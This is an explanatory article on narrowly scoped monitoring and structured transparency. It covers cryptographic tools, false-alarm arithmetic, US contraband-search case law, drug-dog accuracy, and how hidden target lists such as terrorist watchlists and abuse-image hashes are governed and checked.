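# Structured transparency and narrowly scoped monitoring for specific dangerous activities

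## What narrowly scoped monitoring is

Narrowly scoped monitoring is surveillance or inspection that aims to establish only whether a specific forbidden act has taken place or a specific forbidden object is present. A company that sells synthetic DNA might screen its orders for the sequences of a pandemic virus and learn nothing else about its customers' research. An arms inspector might confirm that a warhead's core is gone without learning how the warhead works. The body that runs a monitor is its operator, and a flag is a report that something matches the monitor's target. Everything else about the people or places being monitored should stay hidden from both the operator and outsiders.

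In a talk at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, explained the idea with the example of a police officer and a bag that may hold a bomb. Without a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer can either open the bag and see everything in it, perhaps including quite personal items, or leave it shut and learn nothing about the bomb. With a dog, the officer searches the bag only if the dog barks. An ideal dog would reveal only whether the bag holds a bomb, though real detection dogs may be less accurate. The method also makes the officer fairly easy to hold to account, since the bag's owner can see that the officer used a dog and can hear whether it barked.

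Garfinkel argued more broadly that surveillance can be either oppressive or ineffective. It can become oppressive as governments collect more data and get better at acting on it; he mentioned cameras in some Chinese provinces that recognize jaywalkers and fine them automatically. It can also be ineffective. For example, synthetic biology might one day let a small group design a pathogen that harms very large numbers of people, with nobody in a position to notice. On the usual view, reducing one of these risks increases the other. Agencies make a similar argument about accountability, saying that if they published their rules for selecting people to search, people could get around them.

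Garfinkel did not deny these trade-offs, but he thought technology could reduce them. Software can screen data first, so that analysts see only what it flags. It can keep reliable logs, and its operators can measure its error rate, which hardly anyone does for a police officer's hunches. Software is also less prone to some human abuses, such as US National Security Agency staff looking up their partners and exes, a practice common enough to be nicknamed "LoveInt".

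Narrowly scoped monitoring appeals especially to people who fear that mass harm could become easy to cause. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if a technology ever let individuals cause mass destruction with materials available everywhere, only extremely effective preventive policing, backed by ubiquitous surveillance, might keep civilization safe. Because a tyranny could also use such a system, he suggested requiring several independent parties to consent before it runs and giving each decision-maker only the information that the decision requires.

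In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel said he believed that Estonia was already using a cryptographic protocol to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private records. His longer study, *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel 2021), reported that Estonia had not adopted the system. He also judged that nobody could yet build a sufficiently accurate classifier for most crimes, especially very rare ones such as terrorism. Finally, he objected that surveillance that protects privacy helps enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones, a problem that better engineering cannot solve.

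### Structured transparency

Bostrom called his safeguard structured transparency, a name Eric Drexler suggested. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Garfinkel co-authored, gives the fullest account of it. Drexler returned to the subject in 2024 in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, and has proposed a design for AI inspectors. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces predetermined rules about who may know what, when they may know it and how they may use it. The secret ballot, which served the same aim long before the term existed, reveals how many votes each candidate received but not how any individual voted.

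Trask and colleagues divide the task into five components and illustrate each with a letter.

- Input privacy means that those who process information cannot read it. The postal service carries an envelope without seeing the page inside.
- Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work out more from the result than the sender meant to give. The letter's author protects it by leaving sensitive details out.
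- Input verification lets the recipient check that the information comes from a trusted source, as a signature does.
- Output verification lets the recipient check that the processing went as it should. On a letter, an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with the contents.
- Flow governance gives everyone with a stake in the information a guarantee about its use, and it settles who can change the arrangement. Here the sender ships the letter in a safe with a combination that only the recipient knows.

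A monitor can satisfy some of these and fail others. A DNA company could screen encrypted orders, so that no employee reads them, but attach so much detail to each flag that the operator could reconstruct the customer's project. That system would have input privacy without output privacy. The bomb-sniffing dog does well on both but offers little flow governance, because the police could retrain it to find cash and the passenger couldn't tell from its bark. Bostrom had the related worry that even a surveillance system that worked exactly as intended might inspire others that lacked its democratic safeguards.

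Getting all five components at once is hard, and Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty to three problems. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can use it as they like, subject only to legal or social sanctions afterward. The bundling problem is that one fact usually comes attached to others, often because nobody would believe it alone. A bar needs to know only that a customer is old enough to enter, but a driver's license shows everything else printed on it, and a birth date cut out of the license would convince no one. Surveillance video that places a suspect at a scene also shows whatever else the camera caught.

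A common remedy is to let a trusted third party look at everything and pass on only the relevant fact. This creates the recursive oversight problem, because the third party now knows more than anyone else and somebody has to oversee it.

Cryptography helps with bundling, because a customer can prove a single attribute without showing the card, and with oversight, because an auditor can test records for signs of fraud without reading them. It helps less with the copy problem, which Trask and colleagues concede "can never truly be solved". This is a serious limit for the designer of a monitor, because no cryptographic method can make an operator forget a flag they have seen. Institutions and law therefore have to control what happens next. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) later applied the framework to AI governance in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for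 AI Governance Use Cases* and saw uses in external scrutiny, auditing and source verification.

The framework covers how to achieve a given flow of information. Trask and colleagues set aside what the ideal flow would be and who decides. They describe the tools as "morally agnostic" and warn that a system's designers may have different ideals from its users. Even a perfectly encrypted system can be used to manipulate the people whose data it processes.

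They point to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, for the question of ends. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that the gathering and spreading of information must suit its context and obey that context's norms. For example, a patient can tell a doctor about an illness without any loss of privacy, but the doctor would break the norms of medicine by telling the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2007) later summarized the theory's key elements as contexts, informational norms, appropriateness, roles and principles. Even a critique of the theory, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, ranks it as a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

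By this standard, a monitor that discloses only a single yes or no can still violate privacy, for example if a flag meant for a biosafety officer goes to an immigration agency. Nissenbaum herself concluded that public surveillance violates the right to privacy, so the theory does not automatically justify monitoring. The theory is less helpful where communities disagree about the norms, and there are often no settled norms for a new kind of monitor.

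### The cryptographic tools

Most digital monitors rely on a handful of cryptographic methods.

A one-way hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, so Garfinkel compares hashes to fingerprints. It is impractical to work backward from a hash to the data, or to find two pieces of data with the same hash. Two parties can therefore compare files by comparing hashes. But a slight change to a file gives a completely different hash, so ordinary hashes can only be used to find exact copies. And if there are few possible inputs, as with phone numbers, an attacker can hash them all and look for a match.

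An encryption key is a string of digits that controls how a message is scrambled and unscrambled. In the simplest ciphers, the key is a small number, and each letter moves that many places along the alphabet. With a key of 1, HELLO becomes IFMMP. The sender and recipient must both know the key, so they need a safe way to share it. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, gives each person a pair of keys instead. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also sign data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

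A key is a number, so its owner can split it into shares and give them to different people. Suppose the key is 42, and all sums keep only their last two digits. The owner picks two shares at random, say 81 and 30, and chooses the third, 31, so that the total is 142, which leaves 42. All three holders must cooperate to recover the key. Any two of them together know nothing about it, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99. Other schemes need only a set number of the holders, such as any three out of five. A monitor can use key splitting to ensure that no single official can open anything.

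Private set intersection lets two parties learn which items their lists have in common and nothing about the rest. Garfinkel extends the method to three lists with the example of police who know that one person robbed three banks and want to find out whose phone was near all of them. Traditionally, police would collect the records of nearby cell towers, which cover tens of thousands of people, and search them for a number that appears in all three sets. A protocol from 2014 gives them only the names that appear in all three, perhaps one or two people. This is a simple case of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own input secret. Short calculations of this kind were already manageable in 2021, but by Garfinkel's figures, even the most efficient protocols made training a deep-learning system take about a thousand times as long.

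A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Garfinkel explains the principle with cups and balls. Alice wants to show Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls without telling him the number. She puts some balls in a bucket, out of his sight, and announces how many the bucket will hold after she pours in either cup. Bob chooses the cup, Alice pours, and they count. If the cups held different numbers, her announcement could be right for at most one of them, so she would have at best an even chance of passing. They repeat the test, with a new secret number in the bucket each time, until Bob is satisfied. A cheating Alice would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten rounds. Bob never learns how many balls were in a cup, because he does not know how many were already in the bucket.

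These methods protect data only as well as the systems around them. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) points out that an attacker who cannot decrypt a message will probably try to get it before the sender encrypts it or after the recipient decrypts it. A monitor can also use sound cryptography to search for the wrong things.

### The steps of building a monitor

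A designer has to settle several questions, roughly in the order below. Early mistakes are hard to repair later. For example, good auditing cannot fix a monitor that mostly flags innocent people, and encryption does not narrow a list that is too broad.

1. Test whether a sensor or a program can detect the act on its own, without too many false alarms, which are flags on something innocent.
2. Write the target list, meaning the sequences, images, names or rules that the monitor looks for, and decide who may see it.
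3. Choose a way to compare private data with the list without reading the rest. The answer differs between DNA orders, private messages and warheads, and AI systems may be able to act as inspectors where a simple comparison is not enough.
4. Decide when an investigator may open the content behind a flag, and who holds the keys.
5. Record every access in a log that the operator cannot quietly change.
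6. Appoint auditors for the operator, and decide who audits the auditors.
7. Fix the monitor's purpose in law, along with the date on which the power to run it expires. Financial reporting and nuclear safeguards, both decades old, offer the longest record of how well limits on scope hold up.

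## Testing whether an act can be detected on its own

Before writing a target list, a designer needs to know whether a monitor can distinguish the act from everything that resembles it. If it can't, the operator will have to examine the surrounding facts to interpret each flag, and the monitoring will no longer be narrow, however good the cryptography is. The act should meet three conditions.

1. It leaves a signature, meaning a physical or digital trace that a sensor or program can pick up.
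2. Innocent acts rarely leave the same signature.
3. The designer can define it without mentioning anyone's intent.

The last condition matters because no sensor measures intent. Suppose a rule forbids buying fertilizer in order to build a bomb. A monitor can detect the purchase, but to learn its purpose an investigator has to search the buyer's messages, contacts and history.

The table ranks five cases, from the most suitable for narrow monitoring to the least.

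| Case | Signature | Innocent lookalikes | Definable without intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material at a border | Radiation, though shielding can hide it | Medical isotopes, some ceramics and minerals | Yes |
| A known illegal image | The file itself | Very few, if the match is exact | Yes, where the law bans the image itself |
| A dangerous gene sequence | The order of its letters | Harmless relatives; orders from vaccine laboratories | Partly |
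| A suspicious payment | Amount, timing and route, all weak | A great many lawful payments | No |
| A plan for an attack | None of its own | Fiction, research, jokes, angry talk | No |

Fissile material is well suited to being detected on its own because it is defined by its physical properties. Few people may lawfully carry it, border officers can check a shipment against its license, and a more precise measurement can rule out most innocent sources of radiation. Known images are nearly as well suited, but a monitor that looks only for them will miss every new image.

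A gene sequence is harder to judge on its own. A program can read it exactly, but a vaccine maker and an attacker might order the same one, so the rule also has to cover who may buy it. Screening tools also flag some harmless sequences. Whether a payment is criminal usually depends on where the money came from or what it is for, so banks report suspicions rather than crimes. A plan for an attack fails every part of the test, because the offense is mostly a matter of intent and the same words appear in novels.

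A designer can sometimes make an act easier to detect on its own by changing the rule. For example, a ban on buying more than a set weight of fertilizer without a license can be enforced without evidence of the buyer's purpose. The ban will also catch farmers who forgot the paperwork and miss attackers who stay just under the limit, so the designer should estimate the number of each before adopting it.

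### The arithmetic of rare acts

Even a monitor with a low error rate can produce mostly wrong flags if the act is rare. Three numbers determine the result. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all monitored items that really are what the monitor looks for. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those items that it flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of innocent items that it flags. The formula for the share of flags that are correct is:

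*b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The part before the division sign counts the guilty items flagged, and the part after it counts everything flagged.

Suppose a monitor checks a billion items, of which one in a million involves the dangerous activity. If it flags 99% of those 1,000 items and 0.1% of the rest, it flags 990 items correctly and about a million incorrectly, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

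For half the flags to be correct, the false ones would have to fall from a million to 990, which requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.0001%, or one innocent item in a million. As a rule of thumb, a monitor that catches nearly all the guilty items needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the base rate.

A second test is often easier to build than a single test that accurate. The table shows the results when the operator applies further tests, each with the same error rates as the first, to the items already flagged.

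| Arrangement | True flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| One test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.0001% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| Two independent tests | 980 | 1,000 | 49.5% |
| Three independent tests | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Two tests, the second repeating half the first one's false alarms | 980 | 500,000 | 0.2% |

Each extra test misses a few more of the guilty. The last row shows how much the result depends on the tests being independent. Two dogs that both react to the smell of cannabis smoke will wrongly flag the same person, so the second dog adds little. A designer should therefore look for a second test that works on a different principle, such as an X-ray after a dog.

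How many false flags are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Swabbing a million airport passengers a second time would be a nuisance, but reading a million people's private messages to find 990 offenders would amount to mass surveillance.

### Contraband-only searches in US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a magistrate may issue only on probable cause. If a technique is not a "search", they can use it without a warrant or any suspicion. In a series of drug cases, the Supreme Court has held that a test that reveals only contraband is not a search. These rulings are the closest US law comes to a doctrine of narrow monitoring.

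The series began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Place* (1983). Federal agents at a New York airport took a traveler's suitcases and, 90 minutes later, had a dog smell them. The dog reacted to one, which held 1,125 grams of cocaine. The Court reasoned that a sniff is not a search because it leaves the bag shut and discloses only whether the bag holds narcotics. The justices said they knew of no other technique so limited. The traveler still won because the agents had kept his luggage too long.

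Within a year, the Court considered a second such technique in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees had opened a package and found white powder, which a federal agent then tested. The test could show only whether the powder was cocaine, not whether it was sugar or talcum powder. The majority reasoned that because Congress had decided to treat private possession of cocaine as illegitimate, a test that could reveal only whether a substance was cocaine compromised no legitimate privacy interest. A negative result, the majority said, would reveal "nothing of special interest".

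*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the rule to a driver whom the police had no reason to suspect of a drug crime. A state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for driving 71 miles an hour in a 65 zone. While the trooper wrote a warning ticket, another walked a drug-sniffing dog around the car. The dog alerted at the trunk, where the troopers found marijuana, and Caballes received a 12-year sentence. The Supreme Court held that the sniff did not violate the Fourth Amendment, because the stop was lawful and the sniff revealed only the location of something nobody had a right to possess.

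The *Caballes* majority had to distinguish *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Court had ruled against police who aimed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from marijuana lamps. The imager could also detect lawful activity, such as when a resident took her nightly bath. The contrast between the two cases gives designers a useful standard, which is to judge a sensor by everything it could show about lawful conduct, even if it usually shows only the forbidden activity.

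### How often detection dogs are right

Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, objected that the doctrine assumes a dog that never errs, which he called "a creature of legal fiction". A study Illinois itself had cited found that dogs in artificial tests gave false positives between 12.5% and 60% of the time, depending on the length of the search. One court had noted that as much as 80% of the currency in circulation carries drug residue. After an alert, the police open the trunk and see whatever is inside, including private papers.

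A FindLaw commentary, *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs*, replied that a dog's error rate does not change the kind of information its alert conveys. That is true of the alert alone, but the alert also justifies opening the trunk, so an innocent driver loses privacy whenever the dog alerts wrongly. Garfinkel likewise said in his talk that the more accurate the dog is, the less it violates people's privacy.

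Police in New South Wales, Australia, have used dogs to screen crowds for drugs under a law that took effect in 2002. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) covered the first two years and counted 470 operations, in which 17 dogs indicated drugs 10,211 times. Police searched almost everyone the dogs indicated and found drugs in only 26% of the searches. The rate ranged from 7% for the worst dog to 56% for the best, and from 23% at licensed premises to 39% at dance parties. Dogs picked out at least 641 people more than once, and police searched one of them six times.

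The police put the dogs' accuracy at 70%, counting as correct any search in which the person admitted earlier contact with drugs, possibly months or even years before. The NSW Ombudsman objected that the dogs were meant to find people carrying drugs at the time. The law aimed mainly to catch suppliers, but the operations led to only 19 successful prosecutions for supply, or 0.19% of indications. So there were two gaps between the signature and the act, one between scent and possession and the other between possession and supply.

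The review concluded that a dog's indication alone did not give police reasonable suspicion to search someone, and it questioned whether the state should keep the law. But the state later expanded the powers, including to all of Sydney's public transport lines, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. Results were somewhat better in the Chicago suburbs, where police found drugs or drug paraphernalia in 44% of the vehicles where dogs had alerted, according to a *Chicago Tribune* investigation of traffic stops from 2007 through 2009 cited in Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants*.

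The 74% in the Australian figures is the share of searches that found no drugs, not the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent people whom the dogs picked out, and nobody can calculate it, because the police did not record how many people the dogs screened. It may have been quite low, because the NSW Ombudsman's observers saw large numbers of people walk past without any reaction from the dogs.

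In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered what counts as evidence of a drug-detection dog's reliability. A dog had alerted to Clayton Harris's vehicle at two separate stops. According to Midpage's summary, the first search turned up ingredients for methamphetamine but no drugs, and the second turned up nothing. Florida's highest court had required the state to produce a log of the dog's performance in the field. The US Supreme Court rejected this requirement as too rigid. According to a State of Tennessee legal update on the case, the Court reasoned that field records may not show the drugs a dog missed and may greatly overstate its false alarms. The Court preferred controlled tests but insisted that defendants must be able to challenge them. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, had asked for background research and national standards to establish the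 reliability of future techniques.

Controlled tests are the better way to measure detection and false-alarm rates because the testers know where the drugs are. They cannot show what share of alerts will be correct on the street, where the proportion of people carrying drugs is different. Suppose a dog detects 90% of drug carriers and wrongly picks out 5% of everyone else. In a test where half the bags hold drugs, 95% of its alerts are correct. In a crowd where 2% of people carry drugs, only 27% are correct, which is close to the Australian result. A designer needs evidence from both controlled tests and field use, and an operator should record how many items the monitor checks and the outcome of each flag.

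### Location data after *Chatrie*

Location data differs from contraband because almost everything it reveals is lawful. A geofence warrant orders a company to hand over data about phones that were near a crime when it happened. Google, the most common recipient, received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police were looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia. Their warrant covered a circle with a 150-meter radius and set out three steps. Google first gave them an hour of location data, without names, for 19 users inside the circle. The police chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, including movements outside the circle. The police then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

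On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as one. Justice Elena Kagan replied in the majority opinion that the police could pick whichever hours they wanted from a database of everyone's movements, and that "whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds". The Court left it to the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant was valid.

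Kagan's statement is consistent with the contraband cases, because *Jacobsen* also made the result of a particular test irrelevant. The decision relied on the fact that the test could not reveal anything lawful. Location records can reveal lawful activity, so *Chatrie* probably means that a query against them is a search even if cryptography ensures that the police receive only one or two names. Such a design would still help keep the search reasonable, but the police should not expect it to remove the need for a warrant.

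The case also shows that a procedure can be a weak safeguard when investigators choose whom to look at next. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the majority but would have gone further, pointed out that the police first wanted additional data and account information for all 19 users and narrowed their request to nine only because Google insisted. Even then, the records showed three people's trips to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. In July 2025 Google moved this location data from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it.

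### Accurate enforcement of an unjust rule

Garfinkel's objection about unjust laws applies even to a monitor that meets all three conditions. Suppose a government bans a religious book and builds a scanner that recognizes the book through a closed bag and reveals nothing else. The scanner meets the conditions because the book has a clear signature, few things resemble it, and the ban doesn't mention intent. Yet believers would be worse off under this narrow monitoring than under clumsy searches that often missed the book.

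The reasoning in *Jacobsen* is open to this objection because it treats an interest in privacy as illegitimate once the legislature has validly outlawed the object. The majority did acknowledge that owning something privately is not necessarily illegitimate just because the law forbids selling it. In the US, other parts of the Constitution would also stop a ban on a religious book. But a country without such protections could adopt the contraband doctrine, and the doctrine itself would give no grounds for objecting to such a ban.

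Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Jacobsen*, raised a different worry, which applies even when the rule is just. He wrote that the majority's approach would let police set up a cocaine detector on a street corner and scan everyone who passed, or drive through a neighborhood and identify every home with the drug inside. He argued that whether a technique counts as a search should depend on where people keep a thing and how they try to keep it private, not on what the thing is. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg similarly observed in *Caballes* that nothing would now stop police from walking dogs around cars at red lights.

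Both *Caballes* dissenters left room for a different answer on bombs. Souter reserved judgment on searches for explosives and for chemical or biological weapons, because what is reasonable "depends in part on demonstrated risk". Ginsburg thought the immediate danger would probably justify a bomb sniff even if the Court treated it as a search. Their reasoning is the strongest legal support in these cases for monitors aimed at mass harm. It rests on the size of the danger, which the government would have to demonstrate separately from the accuracy of its detector.

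## Deciding what the monitor flags and who may see the list

A monitor's scope depends on its target list, because the same system can search for whatever its operator adds. Software that compares photographs with known abuse images would work just as well on a banned cartoon, and a border computer that searches for terrorists' names can search for any other name.

The US terrorist watchlist has grown in this way. The government created it after the September 11 attacks, and the FBI's Threat Screening Center maintains it. In 2025 the Trump administration designated several drug cartels and gangs as terrorist organizations, which allowed the center to list their members. Within a month, officials added more than 21,000 cartel members and associates to the classified database behind the watchlist, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's news release *NCTC Supports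 Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025). Matches at the borders rose from a couple of dozen a month to nearly 1,000, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Rodney Scott, the head of US Customs and Border Protection, told the paper that this was "not a surge in new threats". In his view, the government was at last identifying dangerous people who had been crossing all along.

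Thomas Brzozowski, a former Justice Department lawyer, objected that Congress had passed the underlying law in 1996 with traditional terrorist groups in mind, and that stretching the law would weaken it. The expansion required only adding names to the list, not creating a new kind of monitor. The government announced this expansion, but a secret list could grow just as fast without anyone outside noticing.

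Publishing every entry would expose that kind of growth, but it would also help people avoid the monitor. Someone with an illegal image could check whether it was listed before sending it. A suspect who found his own name could destroy evidence. In biology, publishing the list would be dangerous because it would show readers which sequences are most worth misusing. Yet if the list stays secret, the public can't check it for names, images or sequences that shouldn't be on it.

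The designer can choose an option between complete secrecy and complete openness. An operator can hide the entries but publish the criteria, tell people whether they are listed, or let an inspector read everything.

### How four kinds of list are governed

| List | Who adds entries | Standard | Who can inspect it | How errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of child-abuse images | Analysts at nonprofit organizations | Illegal under national law | Staff and invited auditors | Audits and complaints |
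| US terrorist watchlist | The FBI's center, on nominations from agencies | Reasonable suspicion, with exceptions | Government agencies and some oversight bodies | Travelers' complaints and lawsuits |
| NSA search terms in Germany | The NSA, after German filtering | An agreement between the two intelligence services | One appointed investigator, in 2015 | Removal by the German service |
| Australian website blocklist, 2009 | The communications regulator | National classification rules | Almost nobody outside the regulator | Review by the regulator |

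The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity funded largely by internet companies, compile the main lists of abuse images. Their analysts look at an image, decide whether it is illegal, and add its hash to a list that technology companies can compare with their users' files. Outsiders can't check the analysts' work because the hashes don't reveal the images and possessing the images is generally a crime.

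Audits partly fill this gap. An outside firm reviewed more than half a million files behind NCMEC's hashes and found that all but a few dozen (99.99%) showed child sexual abuse as US federal law defines it. This is strong evidence that the list had stayed within its purpose, but it does not measure how often matching software mistakes an innocent picture for a listed one, which is a separate source of false alarms.

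The IWF also keeps a list of web addresses for internet providers to block. In December 2008 it added a Wikipedia article that showed the cover of a 1976 rock album, which had a photograph of a naked girl on it. Many British readers lost access to the article, and the filtering also stopped many of them from editing Wikipedia. The IWF reversed the decision within days, citing the image's age and wide availability. A mistake on such a popular page was bound to attract attention, but the owner of an obscure website might never have learned why visitors had stopped coming.

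### The terrorist watchlist and its errors

Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people to the US watchlist, and the Threat Screening Center accepts or rejects each nomination. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the standard for inclusion. Most categories require reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism. For the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding planes, the person must also pose a particular kind of threat, such as an attack on an aircraft. But a category called "watchlist exceptions" covers people who do not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard but are connected to someone who may be a terrorist.

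Even the size of the list is uncertain. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, counted more than a million people on it, including about 6,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites media reports of about 2 million at the end of 2023 and notes that the center publishes no figure.

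The government may confuse a traveler with someone on the list, or list someone who doesn't belong there. The board found that 40% of people initially flagged as possible matches were someone else. Further checks cleared them, but Just Security points out that the first flag can lead to a search or detention.

Evidence on wrongful listing comes mainly from complaints. From December 2021 through September 2023, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent about 20,000 inquiries to the Department of Homeland Security's redress program for travelers. GAO found that only 289 concerned the watchlist. Most of the others involved causes such as random screening, which shows how hard it is for travelers to guess why they were delayed.

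| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Stayed on the list with no change | 171 |
| Removed from the list | 88 |
| Moved to a less restrictive category | 9 |
| Never on the list, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 |

So 268 of the complainants were on the list, and complaining improved the position of 97 of them, or 36%. This is not the error rate for the whole list, because people with a good case may be more likely to complain, and some entries may have been justified when agencies made them. If the board's count of 6,000 is right, fewer than one in twenty listed Americans went through this review. The board also found that the government prioritizes collecting new information over reviewing old information that may no longer be accurate.

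The government normally refuses to confirm or deny that someone is listed. The main exception, for Americans on the No Fly List, followed *Latif v. Holder* (2014), in which a federal court in Oregon ruled that the old procedure, which left travelers to guess at the allegations against them, violated their right to due process. Americans denied boarding can now ask for confirmation of their status and, where possible, the reasons. Nine did so in the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had moved one off the No Fly List and had not finished the other eight cases.

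Lawsuits have also exposed errors that internal reviews had not caught. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, spent years in court before a judge found in 2014 that an FBI agent had put her on the No Fly List by filling in a form incorrectly. In other cases the government has removed people from the list after they sued, then asked the courts to dismiss their claims. The US Supreme Court limited this tactic in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), holding unanimously that Yonas Fikre's suit could continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same conduct.

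Outside oversight has also been fragile. The agencies stopped the board from publishing some details about the watchlist, although they had let it disclose similar information before. Days after the board's report came out in January 2025, President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, and by April 2026 it had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

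### Search terms that parliament could not read

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched the communications it intercepted for "selectors", such as phone numbers and email addresses, supplied by the US National Security Agency. The BND was supposed to filter out selectors that targeted Germans or harmed German interests. In 2015 it emerged that the NSA had supplied selectors aimed at European governments and companies.

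A committee of the German parliament was already investigating the NSA's activities and asked to read the list. The government refused, arguing that disclosure without US consent would damage cooperation between the two services. It appointed a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, to read the list on the committee's behalf. He examined about 40,000 terms that the BND had rejected over the years, including some it had already used, and concluded that the NSA had broken its agreement with Germany. Opposition parties sued for access to the list itself, but in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court sided with the government.

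A single trusted reader is better than none, and Graulich did report serious violations. But members of parliament couldn't test his judgment against the entries, and the government whose service was under investigation had chosen him. Like any inspector of such a list, he also had to work with phone numbers and email addresses that often don't show whom they belong to. Inspectors therefore need to see the reason for each entry as well as the entry itself.

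### A leaked blocklist

Australia's communications regulator kept a secret list of web addresses for use in filtering software. In 2009 the government was planning to make internet providers block such sites and defended the plan mainly as protection against child-abuse material. That March, WikiLeaks published what it said was the list, with about 2,400 addresses. Roughly half had no apparent connection with child abuse, including poker sites, legal pornography, some Wikipedia pages, and the websites of a Queensland dentist and a boarding kennel.

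The regulator denied that the document was its list, which it said was about half as long, but admitted that some addresses appeared on both. The dentist's site had reportedly been on the real list because hackers had used it to host illegal material. That would explain why it was added, but it should have been removed once the site was clean. The regulator's legal powers also covered far more than child abuse, so many of the surprising entries may have been lawful. The public had heard that the list served a narrower purpose, and learned otherwise only because of the leak.

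### Making a hidden list easier to trust

The simplest remedy is to publish the criteria without the entries. Australians could then have seen that the blocklist covered more than child abuse. But criteria can be vague, and publishing them does not show whether officials follow them. The US government discloses the general standard for the No Fly List but withholds part of the standard for the Selectee List, which marks people for extra airport screening.

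A stronger safeguard is to require approval from independent bodies in different jurisdictions, as Apple proposed in 2021 for its plan to detect abuse images on phones. No single government could then add an entry by pressuring one organization. The German case shows how such a check can fail. Two services in two countries handled the same list, but one wrote it and the other mostly checked it for problems, while relying on its partner for intelligence. A safer design would have each body compile its own list from its own evidence, and the monitor would use only the entries they share. But if two organizations each hold a million hashes and have 600,000 in common, the monitor will ignore 800,000 images that one of them considers illegal.

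Appeals can correct errors that approval misses, but only if people know that an entry has affected them. Travelers can complain about trouble at an airport, but according to Just Security, the complaint program does not cover other consequences of being listed, which allegedly include frozen bank accounts. If immediate notice would ruin an investigation, the operator could notify people after a fixed delay. The oversight board suggested that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence against their clients. An operator could also make every entry expire unless someone justifies it again, so that correcting old errors would not depend on a complaint.

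### What cryptography can prove about a hidden list

Cryptography can let the public check some claims about a list without reading it. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed methods for systems that compare users' images with hidden hashes of abuse images. The methods provide three things:

- certification that outside groups have approved the list
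- proof that a particular lawful image is not on it
- eventual notice to users whose images the system wrongly matched.

In a simplified example of proof of approval, the operator hashes the entire list to produce one short code. Child-protection groups inspect the entries and sign the code, and the operator publishes the signatures. If the operator later adds an image, the code changes and the signatures no longer match. The operator must also prove that the monitor is using the signed list.

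Proving that something is absent is harder. Suppose a hidden list contains the numbers 12, 40 and 77, and the operator has sealed them in ascending order so that it cannot change them later. To show that 50 is absent, the operator could unseal 40 and 77. They are next to each other on the list, so 50 cannot be on it. This reveals two entries, but a zero-knowledge proof can prove the same thing without revealing either.

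Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it. A signature proves that a group approved the entries, but not that the group was careful or free from political pressure. A proof of absence covers only the image someone asked about, so an operator could prove that a famous protest photograph is not on the list while secretly searching for a new leaflet that nobody had asked about. The operator also can't safely answer unlimited questions, because offenders could use the answers to test their own files. Users learn of a false match only after the system has flagged a private image.

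### Biological hazards

Research on the weaknesses of a list used to screen for dangerous DNA can be as hazardous as the list itself. SecureDNA, a free screening service, keeps its database of hazards hidden, but researchers still have to find and fix gaps in such tools.

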